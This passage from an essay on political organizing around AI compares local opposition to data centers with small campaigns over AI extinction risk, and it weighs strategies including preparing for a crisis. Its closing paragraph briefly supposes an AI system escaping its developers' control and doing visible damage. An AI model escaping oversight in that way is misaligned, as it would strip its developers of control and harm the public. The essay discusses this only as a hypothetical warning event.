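Like the studies McAdam criticized in his own field, the tracker counts only places where people organized. Without a list of every proposed data center, nobody can say what share of towns did not. Researchers could take a year's permit applications and check each town for petitions, meetings and protests. They would probably find them in well over one town in 20, since opponents now learn from one another and almost every state has opposition groups. But McAdam and Boudet were looking for a movement, a standard that a Facebook page with a petition might not meet even if Data Center Watch counts it as a group.

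Recalls take more work than petitions, because residents have to collect signatures in a fixed form by a deadline and then win an election. Ballotpedia (2026) recorded 33 attempts to recall 58 officials over data centers in the first half of 2026. Ellis (2026) put this at about 17 percent of all recall efforts. The total of 205 efforts was already close to the full-year average of 223. Without data centers it would still have been 172, so they explain only part of the unusually high number.

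Voters removed only 17 percent of the officials targeted for recall between 2010 and 2025, according to an earlier count by Ballotpedia (2026). At that rate, about ten of the 58 would lose their posts. One who did was a councilman in Independence, Missouri, the city where a judge kept tax incentives for a data center off the ballot. In that recall, 68 percent voted to remove him, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Missouri City Overwhelmingly Vote to Recall Councilman* (2026).

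Many other recall attempts failed or stalled before reaching voters. In San Angelo, Texas, the city clerk found that a petition to recall a councilman had too little support (San Angelo LIVE!, *Anti-Data Center Group Fails to Recall Councilman Joe Self*, 2026). Officials in Granbury, Texas, rejected petitions to recall the mayor and four council members, and residents asked an appeals court to order the elections (Rivas Valenzuela, *Granbury residents sue to revive recall effort over data centers*, 2026). The city of Festus, Missouri, refused to put recalls of its mayor and three council members on the ballot, and organizers there also sued. In Mason, Michigan, organizers carried on after a county clerk rejected petitions to recall the mayor (Bouffard, *Recall effort continues against city of Mason mayor*, 2026).

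Opponents also used ordinary elections. Heatmap reported that primary voters in Stokes County, North Carolina, ousted two commissioners days after both had backed a disputed zoning decision. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash coming to key midterm battlegrounds* (2026) reports that Annette Singh and Annie Cannelongo, two full-time mothers in Hilliard, Ohio, said data centers were the top issue in their November vote.

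It is less clear how much of this activity is about electricity bills. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune, complained that the cost of new infrastructure goes to "the consumers of the utility". The first Data Center Watch report lists water, noise, property values and green space alongside bills. In New Mexico, an environmental group challenged permits for wells that would supply a $165 billion complex, and local ranchers and farmers shared its concern about water. Bills also can't explain why the groups form near the sites, since customers a hundred miles away on the same grid may pay just as much.

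Unlike a bill, a nearby site seems to give opponents a location, a named developer, a hearing date and a board of neighbors who can vote no. It also gives people with little in common, such as conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmentalists, a shared identity as residents. The bill then gives people who live farther away a reason to sympathize.

### Extinction

The same conditions mostly hinder organising over extinction. The harm would fall on everybody, so no particular group can call itself the victim. No town board can decide the matter. Someone who thinks AI will kill everyone may also think that nothing can stop it, and would then score high on fear and low on efficacy.

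There has been correspondingly little organised action over extinction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and more than 100,000 people signed it. About 18 percent of American adults, or roughly 48 million people, tell YouGov they are very concerned about AI ending the human race. Even if every signer were American, there would be only one for every few hundred of them. Protests have been far smaller. Through 2025, the campaign group PauseAI's demonstrations outside AI companies' offices typically drew dozens of people. That September, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. These actions predate the warnings of September 2026, which may have brought in more people.

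A hunger strike shows extreme commitment in one person, which a count of participants misses. The few people who act over extinction may each give up more than the thousands who sign petitions against a data center. Later versions of van Zomeren and colleagues' model add moral conviction as a motive, and conviction can move people who have not been harmed. The injustice is also easy enough to state, since a handful of companies are risking everyone's life without anyone else's agreement.

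The antinuclear movement is the best evidence that fear of a distant catastrophe can bring about large protests. Radiation from Chernobyl was invisible, and its effects lay in the future. Koopmans and Duyvendak point out that many modern problems are like this, and that journalists, scientists and activists have to make them visible. But the German movement also had a physical place to protest, the fenced building site at Wackersdorf. Campaigners against advanced AI can protest outside AI companies' offices, but few people live near those offices or are afraid of having them nearby.

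### Organizing around concrete harms

One conclusion is that anyone who wants limits on AI should start with the harms that already move people to act. The records support this view. The number of groups opposing data centers doubled in one quarter, and their members have removed officials and stopped projects. Even small victories matter, because people who have won once are more likely to believe that acting works. For example, protest against American nuclear plants between 1960 and 1995 tended to rise after a company canceled a planned reactor, because success encouraged activists.

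The groups might also turn to larger questions later, as Black churches did. People who worry about one AI harm tend to worry about others, so someone who came to a meeting about noise may be ready to hear about jobs, and eventually about extinction.

The main objections are that she may not want to hear about them and that her victory may do nothing about extinction. A company that pays for its own power lines can still train the same model, and if one county refuses a data center, the company can build in another. Demands about bills are easy to grant because they don't stop the company from training the model, and granting them could remove the anger the strategy depends on. A loss can also end a local campaign. When companies completed a nuclear plant, the activists who had opposed it tended to lose heart and move on to other causes.

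Supporters can answer that enough delays would make computing power scarcer and slow development for everybody. That is possible, but according to Levy, five companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centers in 2026. Compared with that sum, $68 billion of blocked or delayed projects in a quarter is noticeable but not decisive, especially since many of the delayed projects may still go ahead.

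Campaigning about water while thinking about extinction also raises a question of honesty, because the campaigner is using other people's grievances, and those people may resent it when they find out. The objection is weaker if the campaigner cares about both and says so. No study has followed members of a data center group for a year or two to see whether any took up other AI issues, so the hope that local opposition will grow into a movement about extinction rests mainly on analogy.

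### Organizing around extinction

The opposite view is that a small group working directly on the largest danger can be enough. The group need not persuade a majority to care, since most people already favor slowing down or regulating AI when asked. It needs a few people who will keep calling legislators, drafting bills and giving evidence. The data center campaigns show how few might be enough. If the 833 groups had an average of 50 active members, they had about 42,000 altogether, or roughly one American adult in 6,000. If one in a thousand of the people who are very concerned about extinction became active, that would be 48,000 people.

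Working directly on extinction also lets people demand measures that would do something about it, such as limits on the most advanced systems, even if those measures did nothing for Ruth's electricity bill. And people who join because of extinction have no reason to stop campaigning when a developer agrees to use less water. Van Zomeren and colleagues found that identifying with a movement predicted action better than belonging to a disadvantaged group did (0.43 against 0.34), which suggests that a small group of committed activists is worth having.

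But 42,000 people spread over 833 towns have a different kind of influence from 42,000 people with one national demand. Fifty angry residents can fill a council chamber where five members decide, but they have almost no effect on Congress, where AI companies have lobbyists and campaign money. The Take It Down Act shows that a few people can win nationally when powerful companies agree with them, but limits on advanced AI would threaten those companies' main business.

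Small groups that changed history are also easier to remember than those that achieved nothing, which leave little trace. McAdam's point about famous movements therefore applies to any argument that begins with a list of successful minorities. The French antinuclear movement after Chernobyl is a counterexample. It had committed members and a disaster to point to, but no major party would take up its cause.

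A small group's best asset may be its expertise. Legislators who know little about AI need advice, and a few trusted specialists can influence the wording of a law that the public supports only vaguely. This depends more on having a workable proposal ready when legislators want one than on recruiting people through fear of extinction.

### Preparing for a crisis

A third group of analysts expects little to change until something goes wrong. Jain's comparison of AI with the end of Roe v. Wade suggests this view. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Jain, feared that it would take "a crisis" to make voters give AI more weight. Jain and colleagues' polling suggests that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody) if AI did cause widespread harm.

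On this view, it makes sense to have organizations, allies and draft laws ready before a crisis. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for preparing in this way for a "warning shot", an event in which AI visibly does serious but not catastrophic damage. After Three Mile Island, the public became much more worried about nuclear safety and successfully demanded stricter regulation. The post also recommends influencing the media before a warning shot, perhaps with realistic fiction about AI. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, set a precedent of sorts when it opened twelve days before the accident.

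The comparison between Germany and the Netherlands supports the advice to prepare rather than simply wait. Chernobyl helped the German anti-nuclear movement, which was already strong, but did nothing for the Dutch one, which had dissolved. The Dutch case also shows how a government can wait out a crisis by postponing the disputed decision until people stop paying attention. A government could do the same after an AI disaster by announcing an inquiry.

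Support measured before a crisis may not hold once people see the details. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, pointed out that a basic income could mean $15,000 a year or $50,000, and that few voters have thought through the difference. A crisis could also lead to policies that the people who prepared for it would dislike. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, a government might give the military more advanced AI and less oversight.

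The strategy faces a harder problem with extinction, because it needs a disaster that is large enough to change minds, small enough to survive, and that people will connect with the larger danger. Three Mile Island met all three conditions for nuclear power, since people could easily see it as a warning of a worse reactor accident. People would not see a wave of layoffs, or a chatbot's part in a teenager's death, as a warning of extinction in the same way. They might if an AI system escaped its developers' control and did visible damage, but nobody can count on such an event happening first.
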